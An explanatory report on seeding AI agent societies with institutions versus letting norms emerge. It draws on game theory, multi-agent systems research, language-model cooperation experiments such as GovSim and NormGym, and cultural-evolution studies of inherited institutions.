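# Giving AI agent societies ready-made institutions or letting norms emerge

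## What does it mean to seed an agent society with institutions?

An AI agent society is a group of AI agents that interact over time in a shared environment, each with its own objective. An agent here is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose actions, often with a memory and tools. Older research also used the word for robots and simpler programs. Like people, agents that share something need rules about it. Their designer can seed the society, which means giving it an institution before the agents begin to interact, or wait for rules to emerge as they interact.

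*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides a convenient example in GovSim, a simulation built to study cooperation among language models. Five agents fish one lake, which holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if the stock drops below 5 tons, fishing ends permanently. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, they can go on forever. If each takes 12, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 to 80 to 40 tons, and they empty the lake in the third month. By then each has landed 32 tons, whereas taking 10 tons a month would have brought each of them 120 tons over a year.

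The designer could give these agents nothing beyond the lake and the chance to talk. The designer could also state a limit of 10 tons in every agent's instructions, or write the limit into the software so that no agent can land more than that. Another option is to give the agents a procedure for making binding laws and let them settle the limit themselves.

### The basic terms

The fishery is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (here, overfishing) but all lose if all defect. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The remaining 40 tons double to 80, and the group must limit its next catch to 30 tons for the lake to return to 100. If all five share that cut equally, each takes 6. Over the two months, the fifth agent catches 26 tons and the others catch 16 each. If all five had taken 10 tons each month, each would have caught 20.

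A norm is a shared expectation about behaviour, backed by disapproval or punishment of those who violate it. If the fishers all expect one another to catch no more than 10 tons, and disapprove of or punish anyone who takes more, they have a norm, even if nobody wrote it down. A sanction is a penalty an agent receives for breaking a rule or norm, such as a fine or exclusion from the lake. An institution is a set of rules together with whatever interprets, enforces and changes them. The 10-ton limit alone is a rule, but the lake has an institution if it also has a warden who checks catches, a schedule of fines and a way to revise the limit. A constitution is a written set of basic rules that every member of the society receives, whether or not the rules are enforced.

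Some writers define institutions more broadly. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, starts from the economist Douglass North's account of institutions as the rules of the game in a society. North included informal constraints, which would make every norm an institution. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a Cooperative AI Foundation course unit on cooperation among AI systems, uses "institutions" and "infrastructure" almost interchangeably and separates centralised kinds (laws and the people who enforce them) from decentralised ones (norms that members enforce on each other). The narrower sense is more useful for reading experiments, because their results depend so much on whether anything enforces a rule.

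*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) includes governance in its definition of a society. A group of agents qualifies only if shared rules determine which actions it permits, what its members can see, how it resolves conflicts and what happens after a violation. This definition seems too strict for this report because it would exclude five agents sharing a lake without rules, and many of the experiments test whether such a group can acquire rules.

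### Two games

Most of the experiments use one of two games, or something close to them. In the public goods game each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, contributors or not. With n players, an endowment e and a multiplier r, a player who contributes c ends up with

e − c + (r/n) × (everyone's contributions added together).

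The dilemma arises when r lies between 1 and n. For example, with five players who have 10 coins each and a pot that doubles, each coin put in the pot returns 2 coins to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Each player ends with 20 coins if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other four give everything, the free rider ends with 26 and the others with 16 each, the same figures as in the two months on the lake.

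In the common-pool resource game, players take from a shared stock instead of contributing to one, and whatever one player takes the others cannot have. The standard example is a fishery. If S is this month's stock, H the total catch and K the lake's capacity, next month's stock is the smaller of K and 2 × (S − H). Damage carries over from one round to the next, and the game ends if the fishers empty the lake. This is the important difference from the public goods game, where players who contribute nothing in one round can start afresh in the next.

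### From no governance to rules found by search

The designer's options for the lake extend to a fifth, in which a computer looks for the rules.

| Starting point | What the five fishers receive | What follows if one takes 20 tons |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | The lake and a chance to talk | Complaints, perhaps, or retaliation |
| Written rules only | A text that sets a limit of 10 tons | The same, though the others can now point to the text |
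| Enforced rules | The limit, with software or a warden behind it | The software blocks the catch, or the agent pays a fine |
| Self-legislation | A procedure for proposing and passing binding laws | Whatever the agents' own laws prescribe |
| Automated search | Rules that scored best when a program tried out many candidates in simulation | Whatever those rules prescribe |

The row on enforced rules includes both rules that are physically impossible to break and rules backed by fines. An agent that cannot land an eleventh ton has no decision to make about obeying, but one that faces a fine may decide the fine is worth paying.

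Most real systems mix these. A company that puts several agents to work on one project typically gives them written instructions, restricts some of their permissions in software and leaves the rest to them. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes another mixture, in which a central body such as a government issues verifiable identities to agents, and the agents enforce the system by refusing to deal with anyone who lacks an identity or has a bad record. Even agents that write their own laws usually start from something they did not write. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishery in which agents draft their laws as short computer programs, but the designer gave them a small constitution in advance, consisting of majority voting and a checker that rejects any law that would create money from nothing.

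### Where the choice comes from

Researchers on multi-agent systems faced this choice with robots in the 1990s. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. In theory, one programmer could dictate every move the robots made, but nobody would control them all, and each new robot would mean reprogramming the rest. At the other extreme, the robots could resolve each encounter as it happened, through a central traffic controller or by negotiation, but the controller might receive more requests than it could handle, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step.

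Their middle way was the social law, a restriction on what agents may do in given circumstances. Every programmer obeys it and can count on the others to obey it too. If all robots keep to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

A law that prevents all collisions can still be inefficient, as Shoham and Tennenholtz showed for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. Their crudest traffic law sends every robot along one snaking route through the whole grid, without pause. No robots ever collide, but a trip can take on the order of n² steps, even to an adjacent square. A subtler law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and sets an orderly procedure for moving within the blocks in between. This law also prevents all collisions,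 and if there are no more than about √n robots, one that could reach its goal in t steps on an empty grid can reach it in about t + 2n. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, a trip can take around a million steps under the crude law, whereas the subtler law adds a delay of at most roughly 2,000 steps.

People devised both of those laws, and finding such laws by computer is hard in general. Shoham and Tennenholtz called a law useful if it lets every agent get from any important state to any other by a legal plan that works whatever the other agents do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer moves. Finding a useful law, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof uses actions that work only if the law forbids their opposites, so the designer has to find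 a consistent set of prohibitions that still leaves a way through every step.

The result is less bleak than it sounds, because the designer does the computation only once, before the agents start, and can let it run for a long time. The problem also becomes tractable if each state has few transitions out of it, there are few important states, and the plans between them are short and deterministic, or if the agents are built from largely separate components. A society of language-model agents is unlikely to meet such conditions, since the agents' possible actions include saying anything at all.

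The larger weakness is the assumption that every agent obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves asked how vulnerable such a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) added that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether agents could arrive at a law by trial and error when the designer does not know the agents in advance or the society keeps changing.

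*On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) studies the second possibility, letting norms emerge. Its example is a factory whose robots must one day choose between two attachments that did not exist when their designer programmed them. Either attachment works as long as all the robots choose the same one. In the model, randomly paired agents repeatedly meet and choose between two actions. Each agent follows a rule called highest cumulative reward, which requires no knowledge of the other agents. Under this rule, an agent switches if the other action has earned it more in total, over the history it remembers, than its current action.

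For a class of games that includes simple coordination and the prisoner's dilemma (the two-player social dilemma), they proved that such a population will almost surely settle on a single convention if it runs long enough, and never leave it. They also proved that, with n agents, no rule of this purely local kind can guarantee a good convention in fewer than the order of n log n meetings.

In simulations with 100 agents, a well-chosen memory length brought the population close to the theoretical limit in the coordination game, where agents only had to match each other. Forgetting old experience often helped, because it reflected choices that others had since abandoned. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same learning rule was so slow that Shoham and Tennenholtz judged it useless for most practical purposes. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. An agent that defects against a cooperator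 earns 3, while mutual cooperation earns 1, so an agent that relies on its own history can keep defecting for a long time. At least among agents this simple, coordination emerges more easily than cooperation. Even this emergence depended on a designer, who chose the learning rule and gave it to every agent.

Another group, at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, addressed the problem of obedience by moving the rules out of the agents and into the environment, in what are called electronic institutions. Their model was the Spanish fish auction, which Noriega (1997) studied in the doctoral thesis *Agent Mediated Auctions*. *Engineering Open Environments with Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues (2005), describes how an electronic institution divides activity into scenes, such as registration, bidding and payment. Agents enter a scene in a role,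 such as buyer or seller, and a protocol specifies which messages are valid at each point. If the auction requires rising bids, a bid below the last one is invalid. Other rules create obligations, such as requiring a buyer who wins in one scene to pay in another. Designers write and check these rules with a software tool called ISLANDER, and a second tool, AMELI, enforces them while the agents take part.

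The designer of such a system does not need to know how the agents work inside or who built them, which is an improvement on having to trust every programmer. However, Arcos and colleagues acknowledge that the institution governs only what happens inside it. Two buyers who agree elsewhere to keep prices down, for example, break none of its rules.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare institutions, an experimenter has to keep the agents (model, instructions, memory) and the environment the same and change only the institution. If one model gets a court and a different model gets nothing, the experimenter can't tell whether the court or the model caused a difference in the results. Rehm's design comes close to meeting this requirement. Each of eight language models plays the fishery game with and without the power to make laws, from matched random starting points. The groups without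 that power play the same game and have the same chance to talk.

An institution also tends to change what agents know and how much they reason. Agents that read "take no more than 10 tons" learn what the safe catch is, and might fish less for that reason alone. A careful experimenter would tell a control group the safe catch without making it a rule. Agents that draft laws also spend more time reasoning about the lake than agents that only chat.

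In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) varied the institutions and the agents separately in a simulated mining settlement where a central ledger accepts or refuses every action. They first kept the inhabitants fixed as simple programs and changed one rule about the evidence that reaches the settlement's tribunal. Out of 107 verdicts on sabotaged mine faces, the number that blamed an innocent party fell from 44 to 4. They then kept the enforcement fixed and changed the inhabitants, at one point replacing them all with a language model. The amount of work done varied enormously, but the ledger never accepted a false claim that a job was finished. They did not change both together, so their results leave open whether a rule that helps simple programs would help language models as much. Answering that requires testing every institution with every kind of agent.

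## Why might good norms fail to form on their own?

Game theory gives reason to doubt that agents will reliably arrive at good rules by interacting, even if they are clever and patient. A group whose members interact repeatedly can settle into many stable patterns, some of them very bad, and the structure of the game does not make the good ones more likely. The members also have to enforce whichever pattern they settle on, and each would rather leave that work to others.

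### Too many stable outcomes

In one public goods game, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Each player ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If only one player holds back, that player keeps 20 tokens and receives 0.4 × 60 = 24 from the others' contributions, ending with 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. Defecting therefore gains a player 12 tokens, and self-interested players who meet only once will contribute nothing.

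Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that every player contributes everything until somebody defects, then nothing ever again. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. A defector gains 12 tokens once and loses 12 (the difference between 32 and 20) in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so defecting does not pay as long as

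12 ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ is at least one half. Full contribution is then a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

Unfortunately, many other patterns can be equilibria too. If the players expect 10 tokens of one another, each earns 26. A player who defects gains 6 now and loses 6 in each later round, so the threshold is again one half, as it would be for 3 tokens or 17. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at any δ, because nobody gains by contributing alone. Three players can even keep giving everything while the fourth gives nothing and earns 44 every round. The three earn 24 each, which still beats the 20 they would get if the arrangement collapsed, and if δ is at least three quarters, none of them gains by defecting.

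According to the folk theorem, if a game repeats indefinitely and the players are patient enough, they can sustain practically any pattern of payoffs that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result. The players still have to settle on the same equilibrium out of the many available, a problem called equilibrium selection, and patience does not help with it. For example, a player who expects contributions of 20 will treat a contribution of 10 as defection and stop contributing, even though the other player was also following a sensible strategy.

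Agents can therefore fail to reach an equilibrium, or they can reach a bad one. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) scores language models separately on whether they reach an equilibrium and which one they reach. An outcome labelled "Tragedy of the Commons" can be as stable as one labelled "Green Transition".

In a simulation in *Normative Feeling* (2024), punishment made a group's behavior depend partly on chance. Agents drew on a resource in their environment, and in some runs they could punish each other. With punishment, members of each population came to take similar amounts, but the amount differed between populations. With competition alone, members also converged, but on nearly the same amount in every population. Once a group has settled on a pattern, it may struggle to change it, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms formed without oversight can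 become entrenched and shut out agents that do not conform.

### Who pays for punishment

A trigger strategy is crude because it hurts cooperators as well as defectors. Suppose instead that players can see who defected and spend tokens to punish that player. Each token spent takes 3 from the defector. Before any punishment, the defector has 44 tokens, compared with the 32 they would have had by contributing.

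| Players who give 2 points each | Tokens the defector loses | Tokens the defector keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 38 |
| Two | 12 | 32 |
| Three | 18 | 26 |

It takes three punishers to make defection a bad choice, because one fails to deter it and two only cancel the gain from it. Each of the three spends 2 tokens, ends the round with 22 instead of 24, and gets none of the destroyed tokens. If the punishment restores full contribution, each contributor gains 8 tokens a round, but so would one who had left the punishing to the others, which is called second-order free riding. The group could punish those who fail to punish, but someone would have to spend tokens on that too.

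The punishers also have to agree on a target. If they have three different ideas of what is wrong and give their points to three different people, each target loses 6 tokens, half of what defecting earns, and one of those targets may have contributed everything.

Effective punishment can also sustain a bad norm. Suppose a group expects everyone to contribute exactly 10 tokens and gives 6 points to anyone who contributes more or less. A player who contributes all 20 would have 20 tokens before punishment and 2 afterwards, compared with 26 for conforming. The group can stay at 10 indefinitely, although all its members would be better off if everyone contributed 20.

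### A common list of wrongs

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast (2014) build a theory of law around the problem of getting people to punish the same acts. Their model has one seller and two buyers. The seller sometimes has a chance to cheat one of the buyers, and a buyer can respond only by refusing to buy for one period. A boycott by one buyer is too weak to deter the seller, but a boycott by both is enough. For example, if the seller earns 4 per period from each buyer and gains 6 by cheating one of them, a single boycott costs the seller 4 and a joint boycott costs 8. To deter cheating, each buyer therefore needs the other to join a boycott even when the other was not cheated.

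But the buyers disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither can observe the other's standards. One may regard a delivery two days late as a breach of contract while the other considers it acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast propose a classification institution, a recognised source that declares which acts are punishable. It could be a court or a council of elders, and it needs no power to punish anyone. Once it is common knowledge that everybody consults the same source, each buyer can predict when the other will boycott, and so can the seller.

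Both buyers need to agree with the rulings only often enough to make boycotts worth their cost. Suppose a buyer loses 2 a month to what it regards as cheating, and a boycott costs it 5. If the institution's rules deter half of that cheating, the buyer saves 1 a month and recovers the cost in five months. If they deter only a tenth, recovery takes more than two years, and the buyer may well decide not to boycott.

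The model also solves second-order free riding, though only for small groups. Neither buyer can leave the boycott to the other, because it fails unless both join. Likewise, in the token game at 2 points each, deterrence fails if one of the three punishers drops out. In a group of fifty, one missing punisher would hardly matter, so the temptation to free ride would return. Hadfield and Weingast also acknowledge that the rules have to protect only those whose help with punishment is essential, so a group could coordinate quite well on rules that ignore everyone else.

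People will stay willing to punish only if the institution has what Hadfield and Weingast call legal attributes. Many of these also appear on legal philosophers' lists of what makes a system lawful, but the justification here is practical. Someone deciding whether to join a boycott that requires sacrifice has to predict what the institution, the other punishers and the wrongdoer will do.

| Attribute | Why a potential punisher needs it |
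|---|---|
| Universality | People will not help to enforce rules that ignore wrongs against them |
| Publicity | Everyone has to be able to consult the same rulings |
| Clarity, consistency and a single final authority | Everyone has to reach the same verdict on the same act |
| Stability | A boycott today pays off only if the rules last |
| Prospectivity and congruence | Rulings have to govern future conduct and match the rules as announced |
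| Generality | People have to work out how the rules apply to cases that nobody has ruled on |
| Impersonal, neutral reasoning | The verdict must not depend on who judges or who pays a bribe |
| Public reasoning and an open process | People with unusual circumstances need a hearing, and others need to learn from the result |

A buyer must predict the ruling correctly and also be confident that the other buyer and the seller predict the same ruling, that they expect the buyer to predict it, and so on. Even slight ambiguity can therefore badly undermine this shared confidence. Medieval Iceland had an official, the Law Speaker, who could resolve ambiguity by settling what the law was. Hadfield and Weingast count Iceland and gold-rush California among the places that had legal order without a central force to impose it.

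A small group whose members see things alike may not need an official to decide what its norms forbid. The need arises when people start behaving in new ways, as Hadfield explained to Patel (2025) in *Interview with Gillian Hadfield*. Suppose a group agrees that it is wrong to sit under a tree while others work. Then a bow-maker stops making bows and spends the day supervising apprentices. Someone has to decide whether that is laziness or a new job, and the others have to accept the decision.

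### A traffic light for punishment

Sarkar and colleagues express the theory in terms of correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive related signals and none gains by ignoring its own signal as long as the others follow theirs. The usual example is a traffic light. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) analyses a family of games of this kind.

Suppose two drivers reach a crossroads. If both stop, each gets 3. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each driver stop half the time, for an average of 2 each. A light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other raises the average to 2.5. Neither driver wants to disobey, because a driver who sees red knows the other is about to go, and one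 who sees green knows the other will stop.

Drivers can do even better if the light sometimes shows red to both, since they get 3 each when both stop. But if it does so more than a third of the time, a driver who sees red will find it worth the risk to go, because the other driver is likely enough to have stopped too.

A classification institution gives this kind of signal about punishment. Alongside the original game, the agents play a sanctioning game in which each chooses a classification, meaning a rule about which acts to punish. Let Cᵢ* be agent i's classification when it follows the institution, Cᵢ′ any other it could use, C₋ᵢ* the classifications of all the others when they follow the institution, and vᵢ agent i's payoff in the sanctioning game. The institution implements a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent and every alternative,

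E[vᵢ(Cᵢ*, C₋ᵢ*)] > E[vᵢ(Cᵢ′, C₋ᵢ*)],

where E is the average over the classifications the institution might announce. In words, an agent expects to do worse by punishing according to its own ideas than by punishing what the institution names, provided the others do the latter. To resolve the social dilemma, the resulting sanctions must also outweigh the gain from defecting, which in the token game means taking more than 12 tokens from a defector.

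An announcement does not make the inequality true. In a single round of the token game, a player who ignores the elders and punishes nobody saves 2 tokens, so following them is better only if shirking costs the player more than 2 tokens. One punishment point from another player would be enough, because it takes away 3 tokens, but that player would also need a reason to give it. The formal version specifies what a solution to second-order free riding has to achieve but leaves open how to achieve it. Experiments are needed to show whether language-model agents will pay to punish at all.

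### The orchard experiment

Sarkar and colleagues tested a narrower part of the theory, whether a newcomer can work out whose rules a group follows. Their environment, Normative Orchards, is a farming village where residents can harvest up to five kinds of fruit. At each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to pick. The newcomer runs on the language model GPT-4 and is instructed to be a good citizen, while all the other residents follow fixed scripts. Punishment is spoken criticism.

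Some newcomers had an added normative module. Before acting, such a newcomer uses the module to predict whether the community would criticise each possible action, and whether each chieftain would. A standard learning method, the weighted majority algorithm, gives every chieftain a weight and reduces it whenever that chieftain's judgement doesn't match the community's. The newcomer then takes the expected criticism into account when choosing its action, relying most on the chieftain with the best record.

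In one experiment, a single chieftain called for apples, but the residents picked another fruit and criticised anyone who obeyed. With only one resident present, a newcomer with the module still picked apples, and did so more often when there were more kinds of fruit. With five residents, the newcomer almost entirely stopped picking apples. Without the module, GPT-4 kept picking a high proportion of apples despite the criticism.

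In the other experiment, several chieftains competed, and the residents obeyed the one who called for apples and enforced that rule. A newcomer with the module picked apples at least 90% of the time in every setting. A newcomer without the module often failed to settle on apples, especially when there were few residents to criticise it.

This is an early result, from three runs of each setting with a model that is now old. The instructions stated that the village does better if everyone harvests the same crop, but the simulation did not include that benefit. More importantly, nobody in the village had to create a social order, because the newcomer joined an existing one. The scripted residents had already settled on whom to obey, and they criticised offenders without having to decide whether it was worth the effort.

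A later paper, *Reading the Room* (2026), gives the newcomer a harder task. The newcomer joins a community of debating agents and can see their answers and reasoning only if it discovers and uses a hidden norm. Language models needed an explicit framework for reasoning about norms to do this, which fits the finding that GPT-4 did better with the module.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project that Hadfield co-supervised, has no chieftains. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where the other agents follow one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag or avoiding a marked zone. Nobody states the norm, but a red cross appears on any agent that breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and acting, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

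Claude Opus 5 did best, with a success rate of 55.3%, although it completed 95.7% of the tasks if violations are ignored. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the norm. That comparison is probably the most useful one here for a designer, because it keeps the model and the community the same.

The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their stated beliefs about the norm improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. Other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but the model gave up the belief only after it was penalized itself. Human participants reported relying mostly on watching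 others, or equally on that and their own experience. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. If agents pick up unwritten norms this poorly, a good norm that does form may be lost as new members join.

### Who has to supply the reference point?

The theory shows the value of a shared reference point, but that point does not have to come from a designer. Hadfield and Weingast describe what keeps a legal order stable but do not claim to explain how one begins. In simulations by Shoham and Tennenholtz, simple agents reached a common convention without any outside signal, at least when they only had to match one another.

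Puelma Touzel studies how a norm based on a signal could also spread without a designer. Each norm in the model has two parts: what an agent should do on seeing a signal, and what it should expect the other agent to do. With two actions and two signals, there are 16 such norms. Agents compare how well the norms work for them and switch to better ones, so a norm tied to a feature of the environment can take over the population. Puelma Touzel assumes that agents meet at random and that the environment already contains a suitable signal, which acts like a traffic light even if nobody put it there for that purpose.

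Agents may also be able to sustain a norm by learning it from each other. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that infer their society's rules from how others behave, which keeps the rules commonly known without a court or chieftain. Their experiments cover what the agents know about the norms but don't address why an agent would comply or punish. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) has groups of language model agents discuss a public goods game. Because agents can behave alike without sharing a norm, it measures what they expect of each other as well as what they do.

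Supplying an institution does not make it authoritative either. The chieftain whom all the residents ignored had a title and made a public announcement every step. Hadfield and Weingast list several ways a classification institution can fail. Its members' views may differ too much for any one set of rules to satisfy them, its rulings may be erratic or open to bribery, or the cases may be too complicated to judge consistently. Even a well-designed institution can fail if people are unsure whether others will follow it or keep to their old norms. Hadfield told Patel that using AI to make more accurate rulings would not be enough, because stability depends on most people accepting the reasoning as fair.

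Similarly, a designer can give all five fishers on the lake the same rulebook, with a 10-ton limit and a fine for exceeding it. But if the fishers have to collect the fine themselves, and each doubts that the others will help, none of them has much reason to try.

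## Why do human societies mostly inherit their institutions?

People seldom have to agree on rules from scratch. They grow up among others who already follow some rules and expect newcomers to do the same, so they rarely share the fishers' doubts about whether anyone will help to collect the fine. Inheriting an institution also takes much less time and effort than developing one. Some institutions took centuries to develop, and many people who benefit from them could not explain why they work.

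The theory of cultural evolution describes where inherited rules come from by applying the logic of natural selection to learned behaviour. People behave in different ways (variation) and learn from one another (transmission), and some behaviours last longer or spread further than others (selective retention). The likeness to genes is loose. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich stresses that the models require only a population of people who learn from each other, not discrete units of culture or faithful copying.

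People seem to copy each other a great deal. Typically, a few people adopt a new practice or technology at first, then many in a short time, then the last few slowly, so adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that in models, selective copying always produces this curve, while learning only from one's own experience never does. Copying would explain the slow start, because early on there are few people to copy. This evidence is indirect, since a price that falls over time could also delay adoption.

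Institutions can evolve in the same way. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, this requires only that groups differ in some respect, such as whether they have a voting rule, and that some versions spread from group to group better than others.

### How fast do better institutions spread?

An institution can spread when groups without it die out. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected evidence on how often groups died out in New Guinea, and Turchin summarises it in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in a generation of 25 years, usually because they lost a war and their members scattered to relatives in other clans. Across New Guinean peoples the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. A later review, *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cites the same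 study for a rate of 10%.

These rates imply slow change. Suppose one clan in ten has a better institution, only clans without it die out, and clans with it fill every vacant place. At the median rate, the share of clans without the institution shrinks by a sixth each generation, so the institution takes 12 generations, or about 300 years, to reach nine clans in ten. At a rate of 10% it takes about 520 years, and at the lowest New Guinean rate about 3,400.

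Even these figures are optimistic, because clans also lose wars through bad luck or small numbers. Turchin adds that whole cultural groups died out much less often than clans did. When a clan loses its land to neighbours with the same customs, no custom becomes more common.

Copying can work much faster. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) extends a standard model of imitation to a population divided into groups, where people can also copy members of other groups. In this model, norms that benefit the whole group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions.

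Boyd and Richerson illustrate this mechanism with norms about drinking (Collins, 2012, *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*). Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care more about the present. Puritans disapprove of drinkers, which makes drinking less attractive, so a puritan group does better overall than a tolerant one. Puritans and tolerant people annoy each other, so each group tends to end up with a single norm. The first few converts in a tolerant group therefore have a hard time, but if people keep copying the successful puritans in a neighboring group, the converts can become numerous enough for the norm to take over. Their group then becomes an example for the groups around it.

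Copying spreads institutions faster than extinction does, mostly because it gives groups more frequent chances to change. If one in ten of the remaining clans adopted the better institution each year, instead of one in ten dying out each generation, the institution would reach nine in ten clans in about 21 years. That yearly rate is only an illustration, but people can imitate a neighbour many times in a 25-year generation. Copying also lets a group combine good norms that arose in different places.

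However, people can copy only what they can see. In the Maine study's examples, lobster fishers might notice the radio antennas on a neighbouring gang's boats and get radios themselves. But they might never notice that the same gang keeps better books, in which case good bookkeeping would spread only if gangs without it failed. Many of the parts that make an institution work, such as what its members expect of each other, are probably also hard for outsiders to see.

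Collins doubts that copying between groups should be called group selection, because a norm that spreads within its new group must give individuals there some advantage. The role of conformity, the tendency to do what most others do, is more seriously disputed. Theorists have used it to explain how groups stay internally alike and different from one another, but *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformity makes self-sacrificing help less likely to evolve. Richerson and colleagues (2003) accept that competition between tribes cannot by itself explain human cooperation, since people fight within tribes and cooperate on much larger scales.

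### Rules that people make for themselves

Explanations based on extinction and imitation both leave out that people constantly argue about what the rules should be. Powers adopts the economist Leonid Hurwicz's view of an institution as a political game that generates the rules of an economic game, in *The institutional approach for modeling the evolution of human societies*. The members of a group first negotiate rules, such as how much each must contribute and what happens to those who give less. They then play a public goods game under those rules. The rules of the political game, such as whether everyone has an equal say or a chief decides, come from a constitutional game that people play less often.

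In Powers's simulation, 750 individuals form new random groups of 15 each generation. A cooperator gives up 0.1 to produce 0.9 units of a public good. Each group shares a proportion H of this good equally and uses the rest to reward cooperators and punish defectors. The average of the members' preferences determines H and the balance between rewards and punishment. Offspring inherit their parents' preferences with small random changes.

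Without incentives, a cooperator gets back only 0.9/15 = 0.06 of the 0.1 it paid, so cooperation dies out. Rewards reach cooperators with 90% efficiency, so if a group spends its whole public good on them, each cooperator gets back 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a group uses rewards but no punishment, cooperating pays when

0.06 × H + 0.81 × (1 − H) > 0.1,

so the group has to set aside slightly more than 5% of the good.

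Cooperation survived for most of the 50,000 generations, although selection favoured only what benefited the individual and no group conquered another. Occasionally the average preference drifted so close to putting nothing into incentives that cooperation collapsed, but it soon recovered. The groups relied mainly on rewards when cooperation was common, even though earlier work had suggested that punishment would take fewer resources at that stage. Self-interested individuals can therefore build an institution that works without finding the most efficient one. Here they also had a fair procedure for building it, because Powers gave every member's preference equal weight.

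### Rules whose reasons nobody knows

A practice is causally opaque if the people who follow it cannot tell which parts of it produce the benefit. Suppose a village bans fishing for one month each spring, in honour of a spirit. The fish spawn in that month, so the ban keeps the lake stocked, but nobody in the village knows this. If a sceptic persuades the others to drop the ban, the villagers will catch more fish at once but run short some years later, and they may well blame the shortage on something else.

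People only partly understand even the trade they engage in. Crockett, Smith and Wilson (2006) note in *Exchange and Specialization as a Discovery Process* that learning to take part in the exchange their culture hands down doesn't mean people understand how exchange makes specialisation possible.

Under these conditions, copying a successful practice whole is sensible. If a practice has ten rules, six of which matter, and a reformer cannot tell which six, dropping one at random does damage 60% of the time and dropping two does damage 87% of the time. Copying everything also keeps the four useless rules, but that may be a small drawback. The argument weakens if people can try a change on a small scale and see the result quickly. Powers cites the irrigation systems of southern Spain, whose users improved the rules by trial and error over about a thousand years.

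Practices can also decay without anyone deciding to change them. In a model by Henrich, which Hruschka explains in a lecture, everybody tries to learn from the most skilled person but sees only a fraction of what that person knows. Most learners fall short, but a few surpass that person by luck or through their own discoveries. A large population has enough such learners to preserve a skill, while a small one may lose it. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, whose people lost useful technologies over thousands of years after rising seas cut them off from Australia. The model is about skills, but an institution that depends on people understanding complicated roles could be vulnerable in the same way.

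### How bad institutions last

An institution's age is not good evidence of its quality. The economist Douglass North studied how rules make trade possible between people who have reason to distrust each other. A seller may know of defects that the buyer can't see, and a buyer may take the goods and never pay, so without suitable rules both may do better by cheating. But according to Powers, North emphasised that there are just as many rules that fail to promote cooperation as rules that promote it.

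Institutional change is path dependent, meaning that what a society can adopt next depends on what it already has. In North's example, European states came to enforce contracts reliably through their courts after medieval merchants had developed their own courts. People usually modify the rules they have instead of simply switching to better ones, and the informal norms around those rules change even more slowly.

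Those who gain from bad rules may also control how the rules change. According to Powers, people try to change a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose, and the outcome depends on their bargaining power. Hunter-gatherers typically discuss rules as a group and share food fairly equally. After the rise of agriculture, some leaders used their greater resources to dominate rule-making and direct most of the surplus to themselves and their kin, which gave them still more resources.

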